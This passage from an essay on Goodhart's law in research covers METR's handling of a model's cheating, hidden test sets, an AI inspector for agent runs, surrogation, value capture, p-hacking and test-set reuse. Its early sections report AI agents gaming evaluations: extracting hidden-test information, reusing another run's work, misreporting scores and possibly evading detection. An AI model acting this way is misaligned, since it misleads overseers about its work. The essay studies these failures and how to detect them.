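| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour is the same in all three. Counting cheating as failure makes the model look too weak if it could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that were most informative.

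METR considers none of the figures a robust measurement. It instead used the long-term trend and other test results from OpenAI to judge that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

A researcher faces the same choice when she finds that a contractor copied some of his labels. She should decide how to treat the copied labels before she calculates the results, and report the results each way if the decision makes a large difference.

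### Checking work that someone else has optimised

The most direct test is a score that the agent never sees. The researcher sets some data aside before the work begins, stores it where the agent can't reach it, and scores only the finished version. She should expect the score to fall somewhat because of ordinary regressional error, and can estimate the size of that fall as described earlier. A much larger fall suggests memorising or a leak. The hidden data must also include enough rare cases. If Askarbekuly and colleagues had held back twenty recordings of other speech instead of two, one mistake would have lowered the score by 0.05 rather than 0.5.

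Reading the work can reveal problems that the score doesn't. Every verse in the Quran project had a six-digit number, so a short script could count the six-digit numbers in each program. The count included some legitimate constants, but it needed no human judgement and anyone could repeat it. The researcher can check labels by reading a random sample. If an annotator has guessed one label in ten, a sample of 30 will include at least one guess about 96% of the time, but the researcher will recognise a guess only if it is wrong or the annotator can't explain it.

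An agent may produce far more than a person can read. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) used a second AI agent as an inspector. After each run, the inspector read the logs, change history and edited files, and tried to trace every reported number to a calculation that was actually run. It then marked the run as pass, suspicious or needs review.

The inspector examined 42 real runs and 6 with behaviour the researchers had planted. Each inspection took about seven minutes and cost 59 cents on average. The inspector marked 11 of the real runs as suspicious, and people who checked them found cheating in all 11. Garikaparthi and colleagues warn that it may have missed other cases, and it sent many harmless runs for review. Two of the clearest examples they describe came from Claude Code, yet the inspector marked none of the seven Claude Code runs in its results as suspicious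 and sent six for review. A researcher who uses such a tool should therefore read the runs sent for review as well as those marked suspicious.

One of those examples would be easy to miss in a human colleague's results. The task was to match pictures with captions in both directions. One version of the agent's method scored 79.0% starting from pictures and 0.1% starting from captions. Another version scored 0.1% from pictures and 79.26% from captions. The agent reported 79.0% and 79.26% as the results of a single method. Both scores were real, so a reader would have found the problem only by asking whether the same program had produced them.

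It is also worth asking how any sudden improvement came about. Askarbekuly and colleagues had a record of every experiment, which showed that after 13 experiments Codex was only modestly ahead, at 0.026 to 0.044 against Claude Code's 0.062 to 0.088. Codex gained most of its tenfold lead later, while it was writing special cases. If a student keeps a similar record, the researcher can check his most successful changes against the goal, as she would her own.

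Explanations from the person or agent are useful when the researcher can check them. Both agents in the Quran study reported that one recording seemed to have the wrong label, and refused to fit their programs to it. A human reviewer confirmed that they were right. But Garikaparthi and colleagues' agent reported that its "pipeline is in strong state" when it was scoring about 17 and the existing method scored 3,395.

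An inspection that finds no misbehaviour is weaker evidence of good behaviour when the agent may be able to tell that it is being inspected. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also have detected something worse. METR would worry more if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

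### The limits of a hidden measure

Hiding a measure doesn't help if agents can find information about it. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes extracted information about the hidden tests in METR's tasks. In the Quran study, one Codex run found another agent's unfinished solution through the project's shared history, and Claude Code twice saved notes for future runs. Askarbekuly and colleagues discarded the contaminated attempts. They had not explicitly forbidden any of this, and they conclude that an agent will use whatever information it can reach. To prevent this, they gave each run a fresh copy of the project without the test data or any earlier history, rather than telling agents not to look.

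A hidden measure also becomes less hidden each time the researcher uses it. If she tells the agent its hidden score after every attempt, and the agent keeps whatever improves that score, the score becomes a second target. If she repeatedly uses test data herself, the effect is similar even without an agent.

Secrecy can't fix a measure that was wrong to begin with. At Amazon, a hidden set of books would probably have shown the same rise in coherence, because new books in a small group are also more alike than those in a large one. A different measure, such as asking people to browse the groups, could have exposed the problem.

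Secrecy also makes it harder for human colleagues to direct their effort. A student who doesn't know how his supervisor will judge his work may guess at the measure and optimise his guess. She can avoid much of this by explaining what the work is for and what kind of check she will make, and withholding only the particular cases. Askarbekuly and colleagues took a similar approach with both agents. They told them that there was a hidden test and that memorising wouldn't help them on it, and withheld only the recordings.

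## How a measure replaces the goal in one's own mind

The checks described so far only help a researcher who still wants to know whether she is getting closer to her goal. She retests a winning variant because she distinguishes its score from its quality. If she starts to treat the score as the quality, a second measurement seems like a waste of time, and she can miss any of the four effects. A lucky winner looks like a good variant (regressional), and a score that is still rising after the goal has peaked looks like progress (extremal). Leaving crashed documents out of a test looks like improving the program (causal), and a student's special cases look like good work (adversarial).

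A measure can replace the goal in someone's mind even if they would deny that the two are the same. A researcher who logs the papers she reads, for example, would say that skimming forty abstracts a week doesn't amount to understanding a field. But when a colleague asks how her month went, she thinks of the 160 papers in her log and says it went well.

Accounting researchers have studied this lapse in managers and call it surrogation. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen uses the term "value capture" for a related change in what people care about. The essayist Duncan Sabien has suggested that small, quick rewards train people to pursue proxies without noticing it.

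### Surrogation

The accounting theorist Yuji Ijiri used the word "surrogate" for anything that people use to convey the state of something else. *Lost in Translation* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2012) built on this to define surrogation, in which managers fail to fully appreciate that a measure only represents a strategic aim, and act as though it were the aim. Suppose a firm wants satisfied customers and surveys them each month. A manager who surrogates would be pleased by a higher average rating even if it rose only because the unhappiest customers had left.

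Choi and colleagues explain this by attribute substitution, in which people answer a hard question by answering an easier one. This happens only when the thing in question is hard to judge, something related comes to mind easily, and the person doesn't consciously reject the swap. "Do I understand this field better than I did a month ago?" is a hard question, and the reader of papers can answer an easier one with a number from her log.

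In two experiments, Choi and colleagues found that managers whose pay depended on one measure of a strategy surrogated more than managers whose pay depended on several. That is, they were more prone to treat the measure as if it were the strategy. Pay makes such results hard to interpret, because someone who raises a measure for the money may know that it isn't the goal. But the tendency to surrogate persisted when the experimenters removed the incentive, and when they changed it so that maximising the measure cost participants money.

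*The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation* (Akinyele, 2019) clearly shows the problem of interpretation. It tested 80 people recruited online. Each played the general manager of a city's water treatment plant and chose among nine ways of cutting costs by changing the chemicals. All nine kept the water within the acceptable range, but a consultant warned that they might lower its quality. Half of the participants received a fixed sum, worth $5, whatever they chose. The other half received 20% of the plant's savings, converted at the same rate.

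Akinyele measured surrogation by the number of the option each person chose, which averaged 6.98 with the bonus and 4.56 with fixed pay. The difference was about one within-group standard deviation (about 2.4), which is large for an experiment of this kind. With 40 people in each group, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.4 to 3.5. Akinyele also told half of each group that the city council was rigid and wanted to maximise savings, and the other half that it was flexible and listened to warnings. The council's description had no detectable effect on the average (6.03 against 5.58, p = 0.345).

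The bonus changed what people chose, but it may not have changed how they thought, since even participants who understood that savings weren't the plant's only aim would have earned more by choosing a bigger saving. Researchers can show surrogation only if people favour the measure when they gain nothing by it.

*Surrogation*, a later study of measurement and mental effort, found that the presence of a measure was enough to make managers surrogate, or treat the measure as if it were the goal, even when their pay didn't depend on it. They did so even after being told that the measure was no more important than the others. The study also supports the theory that surrogating takes less mental effort than keeping the measure and the goal separate.

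Black, Kirwan and colleagues looked for signs of this effort in the brain in *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives* (published online in 2023 and in the October 2024 issue of *Management Science*). Participants considered phrases that named measures and phrases that named strategic aims while a scanner recorded their brain activity. Brain regions that respond more strongly to concrete words than to abstract ones also responded more strongly to the measures than to the aims, and regions that respond less to concrete words responded less to the measures. The brain seems to process a measure, such as a survey score, more like a concrete concept, and a strategic aim, such as customer satisfaction, more like an abstract one.

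Black and colleagues also found that greater brain activity and slower responses were associated with less surrogation. They take this as evidence that thinking harder reduces surrogation. But surrogating less could also cause the extra thinking, since someone who is already weighing both the measure and the aim has more to consider and so takes longer to answer.

In *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (2013), Choi, Hecht and Tayler found that managers also surrogated less when they had chosen the strategy themselves. To their surprise, they found no such benefit from deliberating about the strategy without choosing it.

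Acting to raise a measure may also lead to surrogation. Jeremiah Bentley, another accounting researcher, found that people who distorted their decisions to raise a measure they were paid for then came to believe that the measure had more influence on the real outcome. Both the distortion and the change in belief were weaker when people could explain their decisions in writing. He suggests that changing the belief relieves the discomfort of acting against one's own judgement. A researcher who has spent a month raising a score has a similar reason to believe that the score matters.

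### From managers to researchers

Several of these results plausibly apply to a researcher working alone. She has a concrete number and an abstract goal, and she checks the number when she is tired. If the mere presence of a measure is enough, a progress chart that she looks at every morning might start her surrogating, even without a bonus or a supervisor.

A researcher usually picks her own question, so the result on choosing a strategy is somewhat reassuring for her. It is less reassuring for a doctoral student who joined an existing project, because he may have discussed its aims at length without deciding any of them, and discussion alone didn't help the managers. But the managers chose a strategy rather than a measure, so it's unclear from the experiments whether someone who designed her own measure is more likely to see its flaws better than anyone else or to be too fond of it to look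 for them.

The experiments are also much shorter than a research project. A researcher might use the same score for a year, which gives her more time to forget what it stands for but more chances to see it fail. Her goal also tends to be less definite than a manager's. A firm can eventually find out whether its customers stayed, but a researcher trying to understand a new field may never get such a clear answer. These studies make it likely that researchers surrogate too, but they don't show how often or how badly.

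### Value capture

Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, is concerned with measures that people take over from an institution or a technology. Value capture happens when

- a person or group has values that are rich, subtle or still forming
- their surroundings present them with an explicit version of some value, typically simplified, standardised or expressed as a number
- this version, unmodified, comes to dominate their practical reasoning in that part of life.

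Nguyen begins with a relative's long European holiday with two friends who wore Fitbits, wristbands that count steps. The friends wouldn't go to the opera because it involved too little walking, and they cancelled dinners when they were short of their daily target. He doubts that they ever decided steps mattered more than art or friendship, but walking was the only thing they had a clear score for.

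Nguyen's main case is a study of American law schools by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. Before *US News & World Report* began to rank the schools, applicants read about each school's mission, talked to people and visited, and so worked out what they wanted from a legal career. Once the rankings appeared, most applicants seemed to take it for granted that they wanted the highest-ranked school that would admit them. Nguyen acknowledges that some were being practical, because employers look at the rankings too.

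Practical motives explain less in another of his cases. The United Nations publishes the Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life. The committee behind it warned loudly that a single ranking was a gross oversimplification and published a long report on what the ranking left out. Governments largely ignored the report and worked hard to climb the ranking, although no reward depended on their rank.

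Using a proxy isn't value capture as long as the person stays in control of it. Someone who wants to feel better in her body might aim for a number of steps each day, then ask after a few months whether she feels better, and change or drop the target if she doesn't. Nguyen doesn't object to this, but he has heard many people say they started this way and realised years later that they had forgotten the larger aim.

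By this definition, the reader who counts her papers can surrogate but can't undergo value capture, because she made up the count herself. Value capture becomes possible when she adopts a number that other people maintain, such as her citation total or her rank on a public leaderboard.

### Why clear values win

Nguyen argues that a clear measure tends to outweigh a vaguer value even in a person's private thinking, partly because of fluency, the ease with which people take in information. Psychologists have found that people are more willing to accept a claim if it is familiar or printed in a legible font, though neither affects whether it is true. Numbers are familiar to everyone, so Nguyen suggests that an evaluation gains credibility just by being a number. The experiments he cites are about fonts and repetition, and the extension to numbers is his own.

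Another reason is that clear values are pleasant. In ordinary life it is hard to say what one wants, weigh one aim against another, or tell whether one has succeeded, but in a game all of this is easy. A researcher who adopts a simple score for her work gets some of the same relief. After a day of confusing results, she can at least see that her accuracy rose from 70% to 71%.

Clear measures also make it easier for people to justify their work to others. A researcher can write "accuracy rose from 70% to 78%" in a grant report, and a reader from any field will take it as progress. "I now see why the method fails on long documents" may describe a more valuable result, but only someone who knows the work can judge it. Nguyen points out that people normally treat the ability to explain something as a sign of understanding it, so they trust easily communicated claims more than they should. In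 his experience, even groups that agree they care most about something hard to measure, such as curiosity, end up making daily decisions by whatever clear numbers they have.

### What is lost

Institutions need measures that work the same way everywhere, so they remove whatever depends on local knowledge. Nguyen takes an example from the historian Theodore Porter. People in England once measured land in hides, and a hide was the amount that would support an average family. It was smaller in a fertile valley than in poor country, and only people who knew the place could say how large it was. An acre is the same size everywhere, which suits a distant official, but a family can't tell from the number of acres whether it will have enough to eat. Counting "papers read" instead of "papers I could explain to a student" is like measuring land in acres instead of hides.

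People who adopt an institution's measure give up the chance to adjust their values to their own circumstances. Nguyen follows the philosopher Elijah Millgram, who argues that people learn what to value by trying out a goal and noticing how it goes. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he aimed to climb harder and harder routes on the standard difficulty scale, and was miserable. He then began to look for elegant routes and to climb them with as much control as he could, and he came home from trips rested and happy. If he had kept judging himself by the difficulty scale, he would probably have concluded that he was bad at climbing.

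Setting one's own targets doesn't fully prevent this loss. In a slightly fictionalised case, Nguyen joined a campaign to defend the humanities at his university. The campaigners set targets of a 5% increase in humanities posts and a 20% increase in the representation of people of color. Nguyen also wanted to hire people who did creative work, but nobody could track creativity from year to year, so the campaigners left it out. He calls this value swamping. Unlike in value capture, the group sets its own targets, and the loss comes from needing targets that many people can apply in the same way. The same could happen in a research group that agrees on one benchmark so that its members can compare results.

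### Philosophy journals and *The Score*

Nguyen got the idea from his own career. In an interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy*, he says he went into philosophy to ask about beauty and the meaning of life. In graduate school he learned that philosophers rank departments and journals by status in surveys. The top journals mostly published technical work on narrow questions, though he considers some of that work very valuable. He became obsessed with climbing the ranking and "started writing philosophy that bored me".

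His book *The Score* (2026) opens with this story. According to 99% Invisible's *The Score*, a podcast episode about the book, nobody ever told him to care about the rankings, but everyone talked in those terms. After ten years in philosophy he nearly left, then decided to follow his curiosity instead.

This is one person's account, told in support of his own theory. High-ranked publications also help philosophers get jobs, so part of his behaviour may have been an ordinary response to incentives. But he also noticed that he had given up better-paid work for a profession he thought made sense only if he loved it, and was then spending his time on work he hated, which incentives alone don't explain.

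In the book, Nguyen argues that scores can spoil work and yet make games enjoyable because players control the scores in a game. They can adopt the desire to win for an evening because they enjoy the struggle, and drop it when they put the board away. But an employee who ignores her performance targets may lose her job. For people who can't walk away, he recommends some ironic distance. For example, someone with a newsletter can want more subscribers because she has something to communicate, and be willing to lose some of them to communicate it better.

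Nguyen was still susceptible to value capture after working on the subject for five years. He caught himself wanting to reduce his son's screen time, a measure that counts silly videos and elaborate Minecraft building projects equally. His own screen time once shot up because he was reading two translations of Kant on a tablet.

### Objections to the case against metrics

Many people adopt a score because they want it to change their behavior. They buy a step counter to get themselves off the sofa, and it often works. Nguyen accepts this and says value capture is sometimes worthwhile despite its drawbacks. In an earlier version of his paper, he argued that it violates people's autonomy, but he dropped that argument because people get most of their values from others anyway. In the published version, he argues that ready-made values tend to fit people badly, and that this can happen even when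 people choose them freely.

Business writers have defended measures more strongly, in reply to critics. In 2019 Bill Tayler, who helped introduce the term surrogation, and Michael Harris warned in the *Harvard Business Review* that numbers were hijacking strategy in almost every organisation. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Don't Let Metrics Critics Undermine Your Business* replied that such criticism excuses the managers who chose the numbers. It compared blaming metrics for bad management to blaming speedometers for drunk driving, and argued that serious leaders know Goodhart's law and work hard to avoid its effects.

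This is a fair point about responsibility, since a researcher who chose her own measure can hardly blame anyone else. But the comparison assumes that a measure doesn't change a person's aims. Nobody wants to drive faster just because the car has a speedometer, whereas the experiments suggest that people start to pursue a measure just because it is there. Knowing Goodhart's law may not be enough protection, given Nguyen's trouble with screen time.

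A narrow focus can also be useful. In a field study of 27 managers, Jeff Reinking and colleagues found that senior executives designed dashboards to focus the managers below them on chosen measures. The managers who used the dashboards thought their performance had improved, although self-assessments are weak evidence. A researcher may likewise benefit from spending an afternoon thinking only about the number of failing tests, provided she later checks whether the program has become more useful.

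Nguyen also relies on feelings to judge whether a value fits, treating interest and engagement as good signs and boredom as a bad one. That is reasonable for a hobby, but good research often includes months of dull work, such as checking labels or repeating someone's experiment. A researcher who avoided everything that bored her would be using her own interest as a proxy for the value of the work, and could select for exciting results that aren't true.

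### Small rewards and the bathroom scale

Sabien wrote *Goodhart’s Imperius* for a class he taught around 2017 at the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning. The title refers to a mind-control spell in the Harry Potter books. Sabien describes the essay's status as "mixed/speculative". It rests on four claims:

- Goodhart's law is true.
- A reward or punishment can be very small and still shape behaviour, provided that it comes quickly enough.
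- People's past experience gives them an immediate sense of whether to approach or avoid something, such as a doctor's feeling that a line of investigation will lead nowhere.
- The brain uses these feelings to train behaviour, often without the person noticing.

Sabien supports the second claim with the example of clicker training. A dog's trainer uses a click that the dog has learned to associate with treats, because the click can follow the right behaviour faster than a piece of cheese can. Sabien admits that the claim isn't literally true, since an infinitely small reward wouldn't have a large effect, but thinks it holds in practice even for a passing thought.

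To support the fourth claim, Sabien describes experiments in which monkeys got a squirt of juice when they did what the experimenters wanted. At first the juice triggered a spike of dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain that reinforces whatever the animal has just done. The experimenters also showed a "victory" screen each time, and after a while the screen triggered the spike instead. Sabien takes this to mean that the monkeys' brains had begun to reward a proxy for juice. Since proxies are never perfect, he concludes that people's brains must be training them slightly wrong.

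His main example is a man who wants to lose weight and weighs himself every day. He feels good when the number is low and bad when it is high. It is easier for him to avoid seeing a high number than to produce a low one. Each time he glances at the scale he feels a small pang, which comes so quickly that it discourages him from looking. After enough of these pangs, he stops noticing the scale and doesn't realize that he has stopped. He would still say that he wants to lose weight, but he has lost the measurement he could use to tell whether he is succeeding.

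A researcher could stop using a check in the same way. Suppose she has a quick test that takes ten minutes and usually gives good results, and a slow test that takes a day, measures her goal more closely and usually gives bad results. If Sabien is right, she'll come to run the slow test less often without deciding to. Her records could help show whether this is happening, because the gaps between slow tests should grow longer after bad results.

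Sabien estimates the chance that the whole story is true. He gives each of the four claims a probability of 70%, then halves the product for general scepticism:

0.7⁴ × 0.5 ≈ 0.12

He thinks 12% is high enough to be worth guarding against. He notes that the calculation treats the claims as independent, and the inputs are only illustrative. One reader thought 12% was too low, because the account seemed only a small step beyond mainstream neuroscience. Another reader was often late and used to swear when checking the time. One day this reader swore at the watch before working out what it showed, though there was still plenty of time. Such stories suggest that a feeling can become attached to the act of checking, but they don't show how common this is or how much it changes what people do.

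A third commenter found the essay too pessimistic, arguing that people function fairly well, which suggests that their brains have learned to pursue the real goal or that most proxies are good enough. The commenter wanted a rough ratio of useful proxies to harmful ones. Sabien called the point sound "but still not reassuring". He thought evolution had made human brains only just adequate for the conditions of the distant past, so even small changes in those conditions can cause widespread trouble, such as obesity and depression. He agreed that a list of proxies that still work and proxies that don't would be useful, but he didn't provide one.

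The commenter is probably right about everyday life, where people get plenty of quick feedback on what they care about. Someone who judges food by its smell soon finds out when she is wrong. Researchers have less protection, because a new score can provide feedback within minutes while the goal may take years to judge. This difference supports Sabien's worry better than his argument from evolution does, though it isn't evidence that the training happens as he describes.

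### A researcher who knows that citations are not the goal

A researcher might sincerely say that she wants to understand why language models make mistakes, and that citations are a poor guide to this. She can write a survey of existing methods, which she expects to get 200 citations, or spend a year on one puzzling kind of error, which might get 20. She chooses the survey, as she has chosen the more citable project every time for five years.

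She may have good reasons. If her contract is up for renewal and the committee counts citations, she may need to write the survey so that she can work on errors later. Nguyen would count this as ordinary instrumental use of a metric, as long as the researcher weighs citations against her other aims. She should then be able to say roughly how many citations she would give up for a better project and when she will stop needing them.

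If she can't, her case matches what Nguyen calls application capture, in which a person's stated values stay the same but the measure determines how she applies them. His example is an academic who would always have said he cares about truth and understanding, but who judges each article by its citations and the journal's rank, and then writes more articles like the ones that did well.

She is also surrogating, or confusing citations with understanding, if she feels sure that the survey would contribute more to understanding and her only evidence is that many people would cite it. She isn't if she says that the year on errors would teach her more but that she is writing the survey anyway. She can surrogate even though she has said that citations are a poor guide in general, because surrogation can occur in a single judgement.

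Value capture and surrogation can also occur separately. A researcher who finds it exhausting to decide what matters might knowingly adopt citations as her standard instead. That would be value capture without surrogation, because she isn't mistaken about what citations are. The reader of papers does make that kind of mistake, but she invented the count herself, so hers is not a case of value capture.

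Sabien's account describes a possible cause, so it could be true alongside either of the others. Perhaps the researcher feels a moment of pleasure whenever she gets an email saying that someone has cited her. Citable topics would then come to seem promising as soon as she thought of them, and she would sincerely give other reasons for preferring them.

| | What has gone wrong | Must the measure come from outside? | A question to ask her |
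|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogation | She mistakes citations for understanding | No | Which project would teach you more, and how do you know? |
| Value capture | Citations decide what she does | Yes | How many citations would you give up for the better project? |
| Training by small rewards | Citable topics feel promising before she has thought about them | No | Do these topics still appeal to you after six months without citation alerts? |

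The remedy depends on the answer. Comparing the projects without looking at expected citations could correct a surrogate judgement, and switching off the alerts could weaken a habit built by quick rewards. If she already sees that the other project is better, neither step is likely to be enough, and she needs to decide what besides citations will count as a good year's work.

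## Analysis choices and reused test data as optimisation pressure

A researcher can optimise a proxy without meaning to, even if she keeps her real goal in mind. Every project involves dozens of small decisions, such as which data to leave out, when to stop collecting more and which version of a program to keep. If she makes them after seeing how each option changes her result, she is selecting options by their results. The proxy has usually been the p-value in psychology and is the test set score in machine learning, where researchers disagree about how much harm reusing a test set does.

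### The p-value as a proxy

A psychologist comparing two groups can't directly observe whether the difference between them reflects a real effect, so she calculates a p-value, the probability of getting a difference at least as large as hers if there were no real effect. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant. If she chooses her analysis in advance and there is no effect, she will get a false positive 5% of the time.

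*False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) showed how quickly this rate rises when a researcher doesn't decide in advance how to collect and analyse her data. The paper calls these choices "researcher degrees of freedom". In roughly 30 articles, Simmons and his colleagues found that researchers disagreed widely about which reaction times were too fast to count. Some dropped the fastest 2.5%, and others dropped anything under 100, 150, 200 or 300 milliseconds. None of these rules is necessarily wrong, so a researcher can sincerely defend whichever one gives her a significant result.

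Simmons and colleagues then generated 15,000 samples of random numbers with no effect in them, each starting with two groups of 20. They counted how often at least one analysis came out significant when a researcher had four common kinds of flexibility.

| Liberties taken | False positives at p < 0.05 |
|---|---|
| Choosing between two related outcomes or their average | 9.5% |
| Adding 10 people per group if the first test fails | 7.7% |
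| Controlling for gender, or for its interaction with the treatment, if that helps | 11.7% |
| Running three conditions and dropping one if that helps | 12.6% |
| Outcomes and extra people | 14.4% |
| Outcomes, extra people and gender | 30.9% |
| All four | 60.7% |

A researcher would get about the same rate by running 18 independent tests and reporting any significant result, since 1 − 0.95¹⁸ is about 0.60. Even at the stricter threshold of p < 0.01, the four liberties together still produce false positives 21.5% of the time, more than 20 times the nominal 1% rate.

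Checking the results often also produces more false positives. If a researcher starts with 10 people per group, tests again after adding each further person per group, and stops when the result is significant or each group reaches 50, she will find a nonexistent effect 22% of the time. Many colleagues of Simmons and his co-authors believed that this habit was harmless.

To show that truthful reporting does not prevent false positives, they ran an experiment. Twenty students listened either to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or to an instrumental piece. After an adjustment for their fathers' ages, those who heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger by birth date than the others (p = 0.040). This account is true, but it leaves out that there were 34 students in total and a third song, that the experimenters checked for significance after about every ten students, and that they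 asked the students ten other questions. Without the adjustment, the p-value was 0.33.

This is regressional Goodhart, because when someone picks an analysis for its low p-value, that value is probably low partly by luck. The simulation doesn't show what share of published findings are false, although Replication Index's *Estimating the False Discovery Risk of Psychology Science* (2022) points out that many articles have quoted it as if it did. That share depends on how many liberties researchers take and how many of their hypotheses are true. Suppose half the hypotheses are true and a study detects a true effect 80% of the time. About 6% of the significant results would be false if researchers took no liberties, and around 40% if they took all four.

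### One analysis can be enough

Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argue that this problem also affects a researcher who ran only one test, if the data guided her choice of test. They write a test as T(y; φ), where y is the data and φ stands for all her decisions about exclusions, groupings and comparisons. The p-value is valid if she fixes φ before seeing the data. If she chooses φ after looking at the data, the test is really T(y; φ(y)), and other data would have led her to a different one.

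Suppose a researcher expects a treatment to help and plots the results separately for men and women. The difference between treated and untreated people looks larger among the women, so she tests only the women, once. If the treatment does nothing, the larger of the two differences will still pass the 5% threshold 9.75% of the time (1 − 0.95²). She would get the same rate by testing both groups and reporting the better result. With ten separate subgroups, the rate would be 40%.

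Gelman and Loken discuss a 2013 paper in which Beall and Tracy reported that women at peak fertility were three times as likely to wear red or pink. Beall and Tracy replied to critics that they had set out to test one specific hypothesis, which their own earlier work had suggested. Gelman and Loken take them at their word, but argue that many results would have supported the hypothesis, including an effect for red alone or pink alone. Beall and Tracy also counted days 6–14 of the menstrual cycle as fertile and compared them with all the others, while another paper in the same journal that year compared days 7–14 with days 17–25. If days 1–6 had weakened the pattern, leaving them out as that paper did would have seemed the only sensible choice.

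Gelman and Loken defend criticising researchers for analyses they never ran. They argue that a p-value is a claim about data that never occurred, so anyone who relies on one has to consider what she would have done with other data. Gelman (2016), in *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values*, applies the same argument to an official statement in which American statisticians asked researchers to disclose how many analyses they had conducted. He agrees that readers need this number but says it isn't enough. A researcher working alone can count the analyses she tried, but her records won't include the ones that different data would have prompted.

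The choice of test can depend on the data even when a researcher follows a mechanical rule. Rubin (2017), in *The garden of forking paths*, gives the example of a researcher who drops a question from a survey if it makes the answers less consistent with one another. This procedure is standard, but with another sample it would have led her to keep the question and so run a different test.

Gelman and Loken argue that the evidence for the findings they discuss is weaker than it looks, not that the findings are false. They think the problem matters much less when effects and samples are large and measurements are precise. A researcher could fairly reply that she reports what she found and would have reported something else if she had found that instead. Gelman and Loken sympathise, but say she must then give up the claim that chance alone would produce such a result less than 5% of the time.

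### How reuse can wear out a test set

Machine learning researchers usually train a program on one part of their data and test it on another. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook, says the test set should ideally stay in a "vault" until the end. If a researcher repeatedly consults it and keeps the program with the fewest errors, she will underestimate its errors on new data, sometimes by a lot.

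How much harm reusing test data could do depends on whether each result influences the next attempt, a distinction that *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) draws. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 programs that guess the answers to yes-or-no questions, and a test of 10,000 questions. If she tests them all at once and keeps the best, it will score about 51.6%, only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing. But she could also use the scores to build another program, by reversing the answers of every guesser that scored below 50% and letting all 1,000 vote on each question. The combined program will score about 60% on the same test and 50% on any new one.

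A researcher who makes hundreds of small changes and keeps each one that raises her test score also accumulates, without intending to, many small gains that are due to luck. For this reason, theorists in the years after 2015 suspected that much of the field's measured progress might not be real.

### Two studies that found little damage

The most heavily reused test sets were in image recognition. In ImageNet, the task is to name the main object in a photograph, and CIFAR-10 is a similar task with tiny images in ten categories. By 2019 researchers had tuned programs on both for almost a decade. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets by following the original procedures as closely as they could, including the instructions for the people who labelled the images.

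Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The best ImageNet program went from 82.9% to 72.2%. Recht and colleagues split a drop like this into three parts:

- the adaptivity gap, which comes from tuning programs to the particular images in the old test set
- the distribution gap, which arises if the new images are harder or otherwise different
- the chance error in the new score, which was only about one point either way.

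To separate the first two, they compared many programs. Later programs with higher scores had been through more rounds of tuning, so if tuning had inflated the scores, the newest programs should have lost the most. They lost the least. On ImageNet the results lay close to the line

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

so a program that scored 60% on the old images would score about 46% on the new ones, and one that scored 80% would score about 69%. A lead of 20 points became a lead of 22. The order of the programs hardly changed. Recht and colleagues blame slightly harder images for the drop, and could almost exactly restore the old scores by using only the easiest of the images they had collected. The comparison can't detect tuning that inflated every program's score equally, but such a flaw would not mislead anyone choosing between programs.

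The study couldn't measure the adaptivity gap directly because the new images may have differed from the old ones. Later the same year, *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, avoided this problem by using 120 contests on the website Kaggle. Kaggle splits each test set into a public part and a private part, usually at random. Contestants see their scores on the public part throughout the contest, and scores on the private part determine the winner at the end.

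In 33 of the 34 contests scored by accuracy, the public and private scores agreed closely across all entries. Among the top tenth of entries in the four largest contests, the two scores differed by at most about one percentage point. The gaps were often larger than chance would produce, most clearly among the top entries. Contestants therefore probably adapted to the public scores, but with little effect. In most of the contests with large gaps, the test set was tiny or the organisers had not split it randomly. One contest used brain recordings from only seven people, and another had a public test set of 90 items.

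Roelofs and colleagues concluded that the danger had been overstated, and questioned whether limiting the reuse of test data makes machine learning more reliable. Few people had expected this, and *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), which itself argues for competitions, describes its authors as "deeply surprised".

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) argues that reusing a test set does less harm than expected partly because many models make the same mistakes, so testing a hundred of them gives fewer than a hundred independent chances at a lucky score. Getting a high score by luck is also harder when each question has many possible answers instead of two.

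The reassurance applies best to large test sets. Suppose a researcher tests 50 equally good variants whose true accuracy is 80%. The best score will be about 0.6 points too high with 20,000 test documents, and about 6 points too high with 200. Kaggle's contestants also knew that hidden data would decide the prize. *Kaggle forecasting competitions* (2020) suggests that the public scores may even have helped them avoid overfitting, because a drop there showed that they had tuned too closely to their own data. Someone working alone with one small test set has no separate hidden data to discourage or reveal such tuning.

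Overtuning occurs when automatic tuning selects settings that do worse on new data than others it had already tried. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found some overtuning in about 40% of the searches it examined.

### Twenty-seven private attempts

Kaggle contests have public rules and use a private test to decide the final ranking. Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking of language models, had no such final test. Its visitors type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and a statistical model turns the votes into scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that the Arena let a few companies test several versions privately and publish only the one they preferred. Meta was privately testing 27 versions in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4.

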